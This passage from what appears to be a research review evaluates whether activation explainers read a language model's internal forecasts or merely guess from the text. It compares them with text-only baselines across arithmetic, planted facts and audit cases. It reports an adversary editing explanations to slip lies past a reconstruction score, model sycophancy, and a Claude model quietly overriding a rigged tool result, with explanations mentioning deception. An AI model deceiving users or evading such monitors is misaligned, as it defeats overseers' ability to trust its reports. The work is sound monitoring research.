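| Share of the words stated by the AV that were true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
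| Share of the words present that the AV stated | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| AUC of a probe at separating the AV's true and false claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, after an adversary edited the explanations | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The adversary replaced true words with the false ones that lowered the reconstruction score least. These lowered it about 87% less than random false words would have. The score therefore gave almost no protection against deliberate lies, but the probe still caught most of them because it checked each claim against the activation itself.

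The AV still got more than half of its stated words wrong, even though a probe could find the information. Dingeto therefore treats the probe as the reliable part and the explanation as a list of claims to check. RECAP's protection covers only the designated words, and it had no advantage on others. The protection also weakened after 250 steps of further training without the heads, when the AUC of new probes had fallen from about 0.98 to 0.83. A probe shows only what the activation stores, and the target may have made little use of the designated content, since its behaviour barely changed when Dingeto swapped in a different activation.

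With Pythia, RECAP's heads had to recover designated words from text that the model had already processed, so they made existing information easier to find. If RECAP were applied to forecasts, the heads would have to recover words from later in the text, which would train the target model to prepare those words in advance. An explainer might then read real forecasts from that model's activations, but we would learn little about whether a model with ordinary training makes them.

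## Comparing the explainer with a reader of the text

A reconstruction score can't show whether the explainer read a forecast from the activation or guessed it, so researchers also use a text-only baseline. They give a language model the text that the target processed, but no activations, and ask it the same question as the explainer. If the baseline does as well as the explainer, the explainer's score is no evidence that it found anything in the activation beyond the text.

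### What equal scores leave open

An explainer that scores the same as a reader of the text may still be using the activation. The explainer never receives the text, so if it reliably answers questions about particular texts, it is almost certainly using information from their activations. That information could be the words of the text or a result the target had computed from them, and for the couplet either would lead the explainer to "rabbit".

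The comparison is hardest to interpret when the text reader is the same model as the target. Activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the prompt starts with the original text and ends with the question, the text reader computes the same activations over that text as the target did. Those activations include any forecast the target made at the line break, so a perfect explainer would do no better than a perfect text reader.

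A higher score for the explainer isn't conclusive either. Explainers have often been trained to answer such questions, while the text reader is usually an ordinary chat model with a prompt. For example, the NLA descriptions that Bazzani and Mossing tested beat a weak text reader on information that a stronger reader could find in the text.

### Currencies, athletes and constellations

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on question sets that earlier researchers had used to show that explainers work. Each item pairs a short text with a question about something the text mentions. For example, one text mentions the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and its question is about the official currency. The target, explainer and text reader were either all Llama 3.1 8B or all Ministral 8B, which are both open models.

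The experiment tested Patchscopes, which received a single activation, and the fine-tuned explainer from LatentQA, which received the activations of every token in the text. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table compares the fine-tuned explainer with the text reader.

| Question | Items | Llama 3, explainer | Llama 3, text reader | Ministral, explainer | Ministral, text reader |
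|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Country a dish comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
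| Average of the six | – | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 on Llama 3 and 0.27 on Ministral. Its results were also unstable, since running the same evaluation in a different order on the hardware raised the Llama 3 average to 0.49.

The averages give equal weight to 36 questions about food and 1,344 about athletes. On Llama 3, the explainer scored statistically significantly higher than the text reader on both athlete tasks. When each task is weighted by its number of questions, the explainer scores 0.71 and the text reader 0.66 on Llama 3, while on Ministral the explainer scores 0.66 and the text reader 0.69. So the explainer had an advantage on some tasks, but not a consistent one.

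That advantage may have come from the 20-token limit. Chat models tend to start with a preamble, so the text reader could use up its tokens before reaching the answer, whereas LatentQA training had taught the explainer to answer immediately. In a later task about invented people, Ministral's explainer named the right country every time, while the text reader did so only 3% of the time, largely because it refused to answer or ran past the limit. Li and colleagues therefore warn that beating an untrained text reader may not show that an explainer uses knowledge in the activations.

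They had expected an explainer that reads privileged information to outscore the text reader. That expectation seems too strict for these questions. If the target model had already retrieved "New Zealand dollar", an explainer that reported it would only match the same model's answer when asked directly. Their narrower conclusion still holds that success on these tasks is not evidence that an explainer has found privileged information, because it is possible to do well without any.

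The wording of the question can also influence the answer. When Li and colleagues stated in the prompt that the official currency in the New Zealand text must be the shekel, the explainer's output agreed. A fair comparison therefore needs the same question wording for both models, with no hint that either could repeat.

### Answering from recovered text

The text reader has the exact words, but an explainer that guesses from the gist must first recover them from the activation. Li and colleagues tested whether recovered text is enough to answer the questions put to the explainer. They trained models called inverters on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from activations at layer 15. They gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama 3, which never received an activation, and asked it the same questions.

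Text rebuilt from the activations of every token was nearly perfect, with a BLEU score of about 95. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. With a single activation, the best inverter scored only 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and replaced two brothers named Snow with two named Swan. The sentence kept its form and general subject, but most names were wrong.

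Even so, the rebuilt text was often good enough for the tasks. Llama 3 averaged 0.64 on the six tasks when it was given the text rebuilt from all activations, compared with 0.61 for the fine-tuned explainer at the same layer. Llama 3 averaged about 0.3 when the text was rebuilt from one activation.

Patchscopes averaged 0.38 from one activation, but the scoring was generous. Li and colleagues inserted the activation into each layer of the explainer in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any output contained the right answer. When they inserted it into only one layer, the average fell to about 0.1.

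The single-activation result is the most relevant to NLAs, which also read one vector. A model that receives a garbled sentence about the wrong athlete can still often name the right sport.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, deliberately built an explainer this way. Their inverter rebuilds a text of up to 64 tokens from its last activation, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. They first trained the inverter to reproduce texts, then rewarded it for versions that preserved names and numbers and let Qwen3-32B answer one question about the gist and one about a detail.

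On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61 overall, against 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for the LatentQA explainer. An inverter built on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another family, scored 0.62. The extra training raised the Llama inverter's score from 0.46 to 0.61, but it also made the writing worse, and 28% of the final reconstructions were largely repeated phrases.

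These figures probably overstate the advantage of inversion. Qwen3-32B provided the rewards, answered the questions and judged the answers, while the other explainers answered with an eight-billion-parameter model. But even if the advantage were smaller, the experiment would show that recovering the text and reasoning from it can match a trained oracle on questions about the text. The source text contains the answers, so these questions can't test whether an oracle also finds the target's own conclusions.

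### Oracles against readers of a short segment

The comparisons so far concern facts about existing text. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) also tested statements about what comes next in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They used the released activation oracles for Qwen3 models, mostly with the 32-billion-parameter version as the target, and took activations from the target model's middle layer while it reasoned through problems.

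In one test, the oracle received the activations of a short segment and predicted the tokens before or after it. A text reader did the same task from the segment's words. Jakkli and colleagues scored both with F1, which combines the share of predicted tokens that were right with the share of actual tokens that the prediction included. The oracle scored about 38% on the next tokens, compared with 29.8% for the text reader, and about 45% on the previous tokens, compared with 19.5%.

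The result for previous tokens is good evidence of text inversion. The text reader could only guess what came before its segment, while the oracle recovered some of it from the activations.

That also makes the result for next tokens hard to interpret. An oracle that can recover earlier text has more context than the text reader, and language models predict better with more context. The oracle's eight-point lead might reflect the target's own forecast, or the oracle might be recovering earlier text and making an ordinary prediction from it. A text reader given everything up to the end of the segment would probably score well above 29.8%.

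Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then correct themselves or change their approach. Just before a model does this, it hasn't written its reason yet, so the oracle's answer is a forecast. The researchers generated 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems and selected points where the model backtracked and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The oracle received activations from a few tokens around each point, and in one case it received only those for the number "-4006" and the full stop after it.

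About 10% of the explainer's answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turns. They also tested text readers with less context. A reader given only the words of the segment got 0 of 181 cases right, and one also given the user's problem got 51 right. A baseline can therefore look very weak because it has too little text.

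The remaining 100 turns are the best candidates for forecasts that the oracle read rather than guessed. But some turns can pass the filter even if the oracle only guesses, because two guessers won't always be right about the same turns. If the oracle and the reader of the text were each right 10% of the time, independently of each other, the oracle would be right and the reader wrong on 9% of all turns (0.1 × 0.9).

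A fair comparison also needs the turns that the text reader got right and the oracle got wrong. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares these two kinds of disagreement. If b is the number of items that only the explainer got right and c the number that only the text reader got right, then

test statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. With b = 100 and c = 100, the statistic is zero and the oracle has no advantage. With b = 100 and c = 20, it is about 53, which would be strong evidence that the oracle had something the text reader lacked.

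In an easier version, the oracle chose among four possible reasons and was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a text reader given little more than the word "Wait". With only 15 questions, the difference is about three answers. The text reader still beat the 25% expected by chance, so some answers could probably be guessed from the options alone.

### The same words after different beginnings

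An experimenter can prevent an oracle from relying on nearby words by keeping them fixed and changing what came before. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that lacked a necessary fact. In one pair, the complete problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete one gave only its floor area. They found 54 neutral segments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in solutions to both versions.

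The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

The oracle's answers therefore seem to have depended on the nearby words or on a habit of answering a certain way. This result counts against reading, but also against successful inversion of the whole text, because an oracle that had recovered the pool's dimensions could have told the two versions apart. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the problems as ones where the target model doesn't recognize that anything is missing. If so, the target's activations contained no confusion for the oracle to report.

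In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues started from cases where the oracle had correctly explained a backtrack. They introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning but kept the words at the probed position the same. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and they changed the text to check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the probed words.

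Across 15 edited solutions, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the probe. We would expect this from an oracle that recovers nearby text, but also from one that reads the target's state, because a model about to reconsider the units digit probably represents those words. An edit that separates the two explanations would have to change the reason for backtracking without placing that reason in the nearby text.

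### Better oracles and a new benchmark

In reply to these criticisms, *Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes some of the failures to how researchers had trained and tested the oracles. The new recipe trains oracles to predict the continuation of text written by the target model instead of web text, so the correct answer depends on the target's own choices.

It also replaces the LatentQA questions with questions about the target's upcoming reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. This is a better way to train oracles on forecasts, but it relies on Sonnet's judgement of what a text reader would find hard. Training also still rewards a good guess, because the second part determines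 the correct answer.

The researchers tested these changes on AObench, a new set of eleven tasks, with scores adjusted for chance. They started from the original recipe, which scored 0.244.

| Recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with text the target wrote | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

The full recipe also takes activations from layers 21 to 25 instead of a single layer, and inserts them into the oracle at twice the strength. The oracles' specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and a combined score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in usability as substantial. They caution that the language models they used as judges were unreliable on open-ended answers.

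In three of the tasks, the oracle must predict the answer the target would give to a multiple-choice question if interrupted while reasoning, the number the target is about to give for a sum, or whether the target is about to backtrack. In several others, it must answer questions about information that nearby text doesn't reveal. The most direct control for inversion, which is much like the swimming-pool experiment, gives the oracle activations from identical words after different beginnings and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully.

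The researchers call this test relatively clean, and the new recipe improved results on it considerably. The test detects an oracle that only repeats the words at the probe. But the activations also contain information about the different beginnings, so an oracle could change its answer because it recovered more of the earlier text. Passing the test shows that the oracle uses context from the activation, but not that it reads a conclusion the target reached.

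The best evidence for oracles comes from comparing them with a model that read the full text, on the task of explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. Given only the final activation, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5. Its score rose with more activations. With activations from about 20 tokens, it roughly matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text, and with 50 it scored higher, at 2.10. Jakkli and colleagues had probed only a few tokens, so their experiments may have underestimated the oracles.

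But this oracle had been trained to answer questions about text and activations, and the text reader hadn't. Early in the project, the researchers trained a text reader on the same tasks as the oracle, with the full text in place of activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this experiment only once and do not consider it strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they write, oracles could still show which activation contains a piece of information, or help to audit other models, but they would be no more useful for monitoring than a trained text reader.

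The dispute over sycophancy also depends on how answers are scored. Jakkli and colleagues used prompts in which a user's stated preference changed Qwen's answer, but its reasoning never mentioned the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes near-chance results on such tasks to the oracles' tendency to answer "No". On one version of the task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, because it still usually gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases than in the others.

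This explanation is incomplete, since Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUC of only 0.60, on a small set of 20 prompts. In any case, the prompt contains the user's preference, so a text reader with the whole conversation could spot it too.

NLAs have also failed to beat a text reader on at least one question about behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change what a model does. Several tools that read activations, including NLAs, gave no improvement over the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Information about what the model will do next may be easier to find in them.

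### A fair baseline for forecasts

A fair test of forecasts would start with text that the target wrote itself, so that an explainer can't score well by predicting what a human author would write. It would compare each forecast with what the target writes next, ideally over several samples.

The text reader should then differ from the explainer only in its input:

- It receives all the text up to the probed position, including any instructions and earlier reasoning, because an activation can carry information from all of it.
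- It starts from the same base model as the explainer and trains on the same questions for the same number of steps, with the text in place of the activation.
- It answers in the same format and at the same length, and the same judge scores it without knowing which model wrote the answer.

An NLA receives no question and writes several paragraphs, so the text reader it is compared with should also write a description in that style. Otherwise the NLA might score higher only because it lists nine possible endings while the text reader gives one.

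Further runs can then narrow down where the explainer's forecasts come from.

| Model | Input | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | The correct activation | Accuracy of the forecasts |
| Explainer | No activation | Forecasts that its prompt and habits supply |
| Explainer | An activation from an unrelated text | The same, with a normal-looking input |
| Explainer | An activation from a text with a similar gist and a different continuation | Whether the forecast follows the continuation or the gist |
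| Text reader | The full text | How predictable the continuation is from the text |
| Text reader | Text rebuilt from the same activation | What guessing from the gist can achieve |

Jakkli and colleagues recommend the run without activations as a standard check, and one of their experiments shows why. They asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, such as Tiananmen Square and Falun Gong. The oracles sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, because they had learned the facts in their own training and fine-tuning had weakened their censorship. But an explainer may behave oddly when the expected activation is missing, so it should also be tested with a real activation from an unrelated text.

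*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a related control that keeps the candidate descriptions fixed and changes the activation. In a test of rhymes, the candidates could be "rabbit" and "habit", and the activations could come from couplets that the target model completes with one word or the other. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLA explanations of the same text differed between versions of a model trained to conceal different words, a difference that no reader could have predicted from the text alone.

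If the explainer beats its own runs with absent and unrelated activations, but not a text reader given the rebuilt text, then guessing from the gist is enough to explain its forecasts. If it also beats that text reader, and its forecasts change correctly between texts with a similar gist, then reading the model's own computation is a better explanation than guessing, provided that the inverter recovers the text about as well as the explainer can. The explainer doesn't have to beat a text reader given the full text, because that reader may compute the same forecast itself. But an auditor who already has the transcript would still want it to, since otherwise a text reader could provide the same forecasts.

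## Outputs that a generic guess would miss

The couplet about the carrot is a poor test because almost anyone would guess "rabbit". A better test uses inputs where researchers know what the target model will write next, but a fluent writer who had only the gist would be unlikely to guess it.

Arithmetic suits this design because the topic and style of "4 * 7 =" fit dozens of numbers equally well. An explainer can reliably name 28 only if the activation holds the answer, or if it holds both operands and the explainer multiplies them. Arithmetic can therefore detect an explainer that guesses from topic and style, but not one that recovers the exact problem and solves it. To detect that second kind, researchers need problems that the target model gets wrong.

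### The same numbers for every problem

Jakkli and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model arithmetic problems with its written reasoning switched off, and asked an activation oracle what the answer would be. The oracle received activations either from the whole prompt or from only the formatting tokens just before the reply. It named "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

These look like blind guesses. An oracle that had recovered the digits from the whole prompt's activations could at least have attempted the calculation. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates without coming first, but they didn't test this. They also didn't check whether the activations contained the answer.

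Chalnev checked this for at least part of the answer in an experiment with prompts such as "4 * 7 =", using 50 problems at each of three levels.

| Length of the answer | Explainer named the exact answer | Its first digit appeared in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 46% | 52% |
| Two digits | 0% | 52% |
| Three digits | 0% | 24% |

The figure for two-digit answers is 52% partly because the explainer tends to write the same few numbers. An explainer that always wrote 10, 12 or 15 would get the first digit right for 17 of the 58 single-digit multiplications with two-digit answers.

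Since the linear probe found the first digit of every two-digit answer, the activation held information that the explainer failed to use. We can write an ideal explainer's choice of number as

P(number | activation) ∝ P(number) × P(activation | number)

Here P(number) is the language prior, which is higher for small, common numbers, and P(activation | number) measures how well the activation fits each candidate. If the explainer hasn't learned to tell numbers apart in activations, every candidate seems to fit equally well, and the prior determines its answer. Training on conversations and web pages probably did little to teach Chalnev's explainer to read numbers.

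But the comparison with the probe is uneven. A probe trains on labelled answers to one question, while the explainer has to describe whatever it is given. The probe's success also doesn't prove that Qwen3-8B had multiplied anything. Since

log(a × b) = log a + log b

and the first digit of a two-digit product depends only on the range the product falls in, a linear probe could find that digit by adding two terms, provided that the activation stores the size of each operand in a suitable form. In a later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a probe for the digits of a product was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, although the model had probably done little multiplication by layer 5.

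Both explainers were also early attempts. Jakkli and colleagues used the first oracles released for Qwen3, and Chalnev's explainer was trained on about 50,000 supervised examples before a short reconstruction stage. The explainers' failures show that a prior can override available information, but better training might fix this.

### Which of two answers

Jakkli and colleagues also used their sycophancy prompts to test whether the oracle could predict a choice between answers A and B. Qwen3-32B consistently chose B when the prompt hinted at the user's preference and A otherwise. The oracle predicted the choice from the activations just before the response with an AUC of 0.55. With ten cases of each kind, the standard error at chance is about 0.13, so the oracle may have had a modest ability that the test was too small to detect.

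Still, even an oracle that only recovered the text should have done well, because the model had already finished its reasoning, which supported the answer it was about to give.

In other studies, probes have decoded answers much earlier. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained linear probes on the last activation before a model starts its written reasoning. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. *Reasoning Theater* reports that the final answers of two large reasoning models can be decoded from activations long before a monitor can identify them from the written reasoning, especially on questions that need only recall.

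Those results may not carry over to Jakkli and colleagues' prompts. Their probe for telling the hinted cases from the others reached an AUC of only 0.77, even on its training examples, so the oracle may have missed a weak signal.

### When the target is wrong

An explainer that solves the problem itself will agree with the target whenever the target is right. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* describes a test in which the target models gave many wrong answers. They answered about 900 school competition problems without writing out any reasoning first. Publicly available NLAs then explained the activation at the last position before the answer. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on the 123 easiest problems. Each model got 45 of these right.

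| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Target right: explanation mentions its answer | 84% | 78% |
| Target right: explanation singles that answer out | 42% | 44% |
| Target wrong: explanation mentions its answer | 47% | 38% |
| Target wrong: explanation singles that answer out | 0% | 10% |
| Target wrong: explanation mentions the correct answer | 24% | 10% |

The explanations did much worse when the target was wrong, as we would expect if the AV recovers part of the problem and works out a likely answer. But when Gemma was wrong, the explanations mentioned its wrong answer about twice as often as the correct one, and when Llama was wrong, almost four times as often. An AV that solved the problems competently by itself would have favoured the correct answer. However, the AV started as a copy of the target and may make the same mistakes. Many explanations also list several numbers, so some mentions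 will be due to chance.

A wrong answer may also be a guess that Gemma makes only after the NLA's layer. A probe trained on limited data predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer it did no better than always predicting "1". If Gemma had not yet selected an answer at that layer, a faithful explanation could not have identified one. But then it is unclear how 84% of explanations mentioned Gemma's correct answers. Either the activations held information that the probe missed, or the AV did some of the arithmetic.

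In one of the best examples, Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. It wrote 561 instead of the correct answer, 6. The explanation doesn't mention 561, but it does mention Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. The AV seems to have read this mistake from the activation.

However, Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the question and Gemma's answer. When Gemma had to invent explanations from the same information, three out of ten mentioned Carmichael numbers. If an explainer that read the mistake would always mention them, it would be only about three times as likely to do so as one that guessed. The ratio could be higher for the AV, which had not been given Gemma's answer. But of the 763 explanations for Gemma's wrong answers, this was one of only two that identified a mistake with reasonable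 confidence.

The same post describes a clearer case of an explainer solving problems for itself. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, given activations from the text of a problem, could reliably write convincing working and reach the right answer, seemingly just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle had evidently recovered the problem and solved it, so we learn little about Qwen3-8B from its correct forecasts. The oracle's results also depended heavily on the exact wording of the question, which may explain some of the oracle failures in Jakkli and colleagues' tests.

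Reconstruction training does little to make NLAs accurate about numbers. The researchers varied the price of a can of soup in one problem and compared the resulting activations. For all three NLAs they tested, the average activation across these versions matched the actual activations better than the NLA's reconstructions did. As in Denamganaï's experiment with single altered claims, a small change in content made less difference than the NLA's usual error.

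### Finishing the target's calculation

Another experiment used the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that its explanations followed the target's mistakes closely. Qwen writes the answer to a multiplication one digit at a time. For 7 × 24 = 168, the explanations referred to different multiplications:

| Digit Qwen was about to write | Calculation in the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 |
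| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 |

Each of these has the right digit in the right place. This held in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the experimenter shuffled the explanations. On harder multiplications, Qwen wrote 137 wrong digits. The explanations had Qwen's wrong digit in the right place 88 times, and the correct digit only once.

This is good evidence that the AV's forecasts depend on the target's own calculation, because an AV that recovered the problem and solved it correctly would have corrected some of the errors. The evidence is weaker if the AV shares Qwen's faults, which it may. The experimenter also didn't separate out cases where an earlier digit was already wrong, in which the AV could have picked up the error from the text.

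But the target had apparently not finished the calculation at the layer the AV reads. A linear probe at that layer identified the next digit only 50.8% of the time, although the digit was among its top three guesses 90% of the time. The experimenter concluded that the AV must do some of the arithmetic, though it need not do much. The AV could read a few candidate digits from the activation and finish the calculation itself, probably in much the same way as Qwen's later layers and with many of the same errors.

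### A tool result that Opus 4.6 ignored

The arithmetic case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 involves a much larger model. Automated tests had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the tool was rigged to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. Its instructions presented tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also required it to report results accurately.

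An explainer guessing from the tool result alone would have predicted 492. The NLA explanations instead suggested that Opus 4.6 had computed 491 in advance and returned to that answer when it replied, and the attribution graphs confirmed this.

The explanations were therefore right about what the target had computed, but the AV could have worked out 491 itself. The problem was simple, and the AV is derived from a model that could solve it without the tool, so the AV could have solved it too if it recovered the question from the activation. This is harder at positions long after the question, where the AV would need to recover the exact operands from one vector. Li and colleagues' inverters usually got such details wrong when given only one activation.

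The explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness of error, but only at the token where the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer from this timing that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. However, an AV working from recovered text would produce the same timing, because the two conflicting numbers don't both appear in the transcript until that token.

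A more decisive test would use a problem that Opus 4.6 reliably gets wrong and a tool that returns a different wrong number. The explainer would then give a different number depending on whether it read the target's answer, repeated the tool's output or solved the problem correctly itself.

One possible starting point comes from the same audit, in which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as its answer to a problem even though its own working repeatedly gave 24. The researchers suspected it had memorized problems with incorrect answers from its training data. An explanation that named 48 before the model first wrote it could not have come from correct arithmetic. But if the AV had been through the same training, it might have memorized 48 too.

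### Replies in an unexpected language

The early versions of Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages provide a test in which the AV has no problem to solve. The Russian example in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* began with a depressed message in English, sent at three in the morning by someone who mentioned a glass of vodka and whose mother was asleep in the next room. Most readers would expect a reply in English.

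The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, so neither the target nor the AV could have used that word as a cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations named the right language well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. If an explainer picked one of these five languages at random for each transcript, its probability of getting all five right would be (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A general habit of mentioning foreign languages can't explain this result.

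Guessing from the gist also explains the Russian example poorly, because the gist is a distressed person writing in English. This makes the language case better evidence of reading than the tool result. But the AV could still have guessed. Something in the English wording must have led the target to Russian, even if no person would see it as a plausible cue, and an AV that recovered enough of the wording might have made the same association.

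The AV might even have learned to connect certain English messages with Russian from the same faulty examples, which were part of the target's supervised training. The researchers say their NLAs for Claude models typically start from versions that have already been through supervised training, so the AV's starting version may have seen those examples too.

Researchers could test this by giving the AV's starting version the message up to the word before "vodka" and asking which language the reply will be in. If its answer is "English", a shared habit would be a much less likely source. They could also train an AV from a version that never saw the faulty examples. Even without these tests, reading seems more likely, because a shared habit would require the AV to recover subtle features of the wording from one vector, whereas the target had the whole message.

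The language transcripts and the tool case are selected examples, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how often explanations in the audit pointed to the wrong cause. All five language transcripts contained a language switch, so to estimate the false-alarm rate, the researchers would also need to count how often explanations name a foreign language when the model goes on to reply in English. The test on competition problems counts failures as well as successes, but it covers only smaller open models. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* raises the question of whether NLAs for the most capable models would score much better.

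## Knowledge that only the target model has

When the target and the explainer have the same knowledge, a correct explanation could come from either. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by training a fact or goal into the target and keeping it out of the explainer. If the text doesn't reveal that fact or goal, the explainer can state it reliably only by getting it from the activation.

A failure in such a test is less informative than a success, because the target may have learned a fact without representing it at the position where researchers take the activation. For example, a model that has learned a person's favourite drink does not need to retrieve it while processing the person's name.

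### People who don't exist

Li and colleagues planted facts about invented people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up 72 of them, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude and GPT-4o then wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained a target on these roughly 36,000 texts. They made three versions of the facts, each with its own target:

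- Typical facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- Shuffled facts keep the names but mix up the traits. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- Fantasy facts pair invented names with invented countries, foods, sports and other traits. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The fine-tuned explainer from LatentQA had seen none of these texts. It received activations from the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", or the same sentence with another name, and had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for". From general knowledge alone, it could guess many of the typical facts, but it would guess the shuffled facts wrongly and could not guess the fantasy facts at all.

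In two further arrangements, the researchers also trained the explainer on fantasy facts. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Facts the target learned | Facts the explainer learned | Answers counted as right | Country | Average of six traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | None | Typical | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | None | Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled | None | Typical | 0.94 | 0.40 |
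| Fantasy | None | Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| None | Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The clearest result comes from the target that had learned shuffled facts. Its explainer named the country typical of the name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. It gave the typical country more often than when the target had learned the typical facts, whereas reading some of the shuffled facts should have made that answer less frequent. The explainer apparently recovered the name, or something about it, and supplied the rest from its own associations.

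Guessing may account for much of Patchscopes' higher scores on two of the shuffled traits, 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. Patchscopes gets one attempt for every layer of the explainer, and there are few well-known sports to guess from. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts without any activations, it scored 0.19 on both traits.

These results show that an explainer will fill a gap with its own beliefs. They are weaker evidence that it can't read what the target knows, because the activations may not have held the planted facts. The target with fantasy facts could recall 50% to 92% of them, depending on the trait, but only when a prompt such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" called for them, which "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't. In a larger set of 200 fantasy people, linear probes on activations from "My name is" sentences scored only 0.18 to 0.38.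 Each trait had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.10, or more if some answers were common.

A second difficulty with the fantasy facts is that the explainer would have to spell out "Veloria", a word it had never encountered. France is an ordinary word, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the failure on shuffled facts. A fairer test would take the activation at the end of "Mohammad Aziz comes from", where the target has to predict the country next. If the explainer still answered "Pakistan" there, its explanation would leave out a prediction that the target had almost certainly made.

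### An explainer that knows more than the target

For the last two rows of the table, Li and colleagues first trained the explainer on 160 of the 200 fantasy people, then tested it on the other 40, using activations from a target that had learned about all 200. The explainer's average rose from zero to 0.24. They conclude that an explainer may need training on the same data as its target.

They then gave an explainer with fantasy knowledge the activations of an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on these people. A faithful explainer would have scored zero, since the target had no information about their traits, but this one averaged 0.27. The two tests may not cover exactly the same people, so the small difference between the averages means little, but the explainer clearly did not need a target trained on the facts. It could have recognized the name in the activations and recalled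 the person's traits from its own training, or picked common answers from the short list for each trait.

Similarly, in the tests on politically sensitive topics, activation oracles answered about as fully without activations as with them.

### Models with a secret word

With secret-word models, the explainer needs to know nothing about the planted fact beyond an ordinary English word. Researchers fine-tune a model to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about one word, such as "moon", but never writes it. Such a model is a model organism, which is a model that researchers give a known hidden property so they can test their tools on it.

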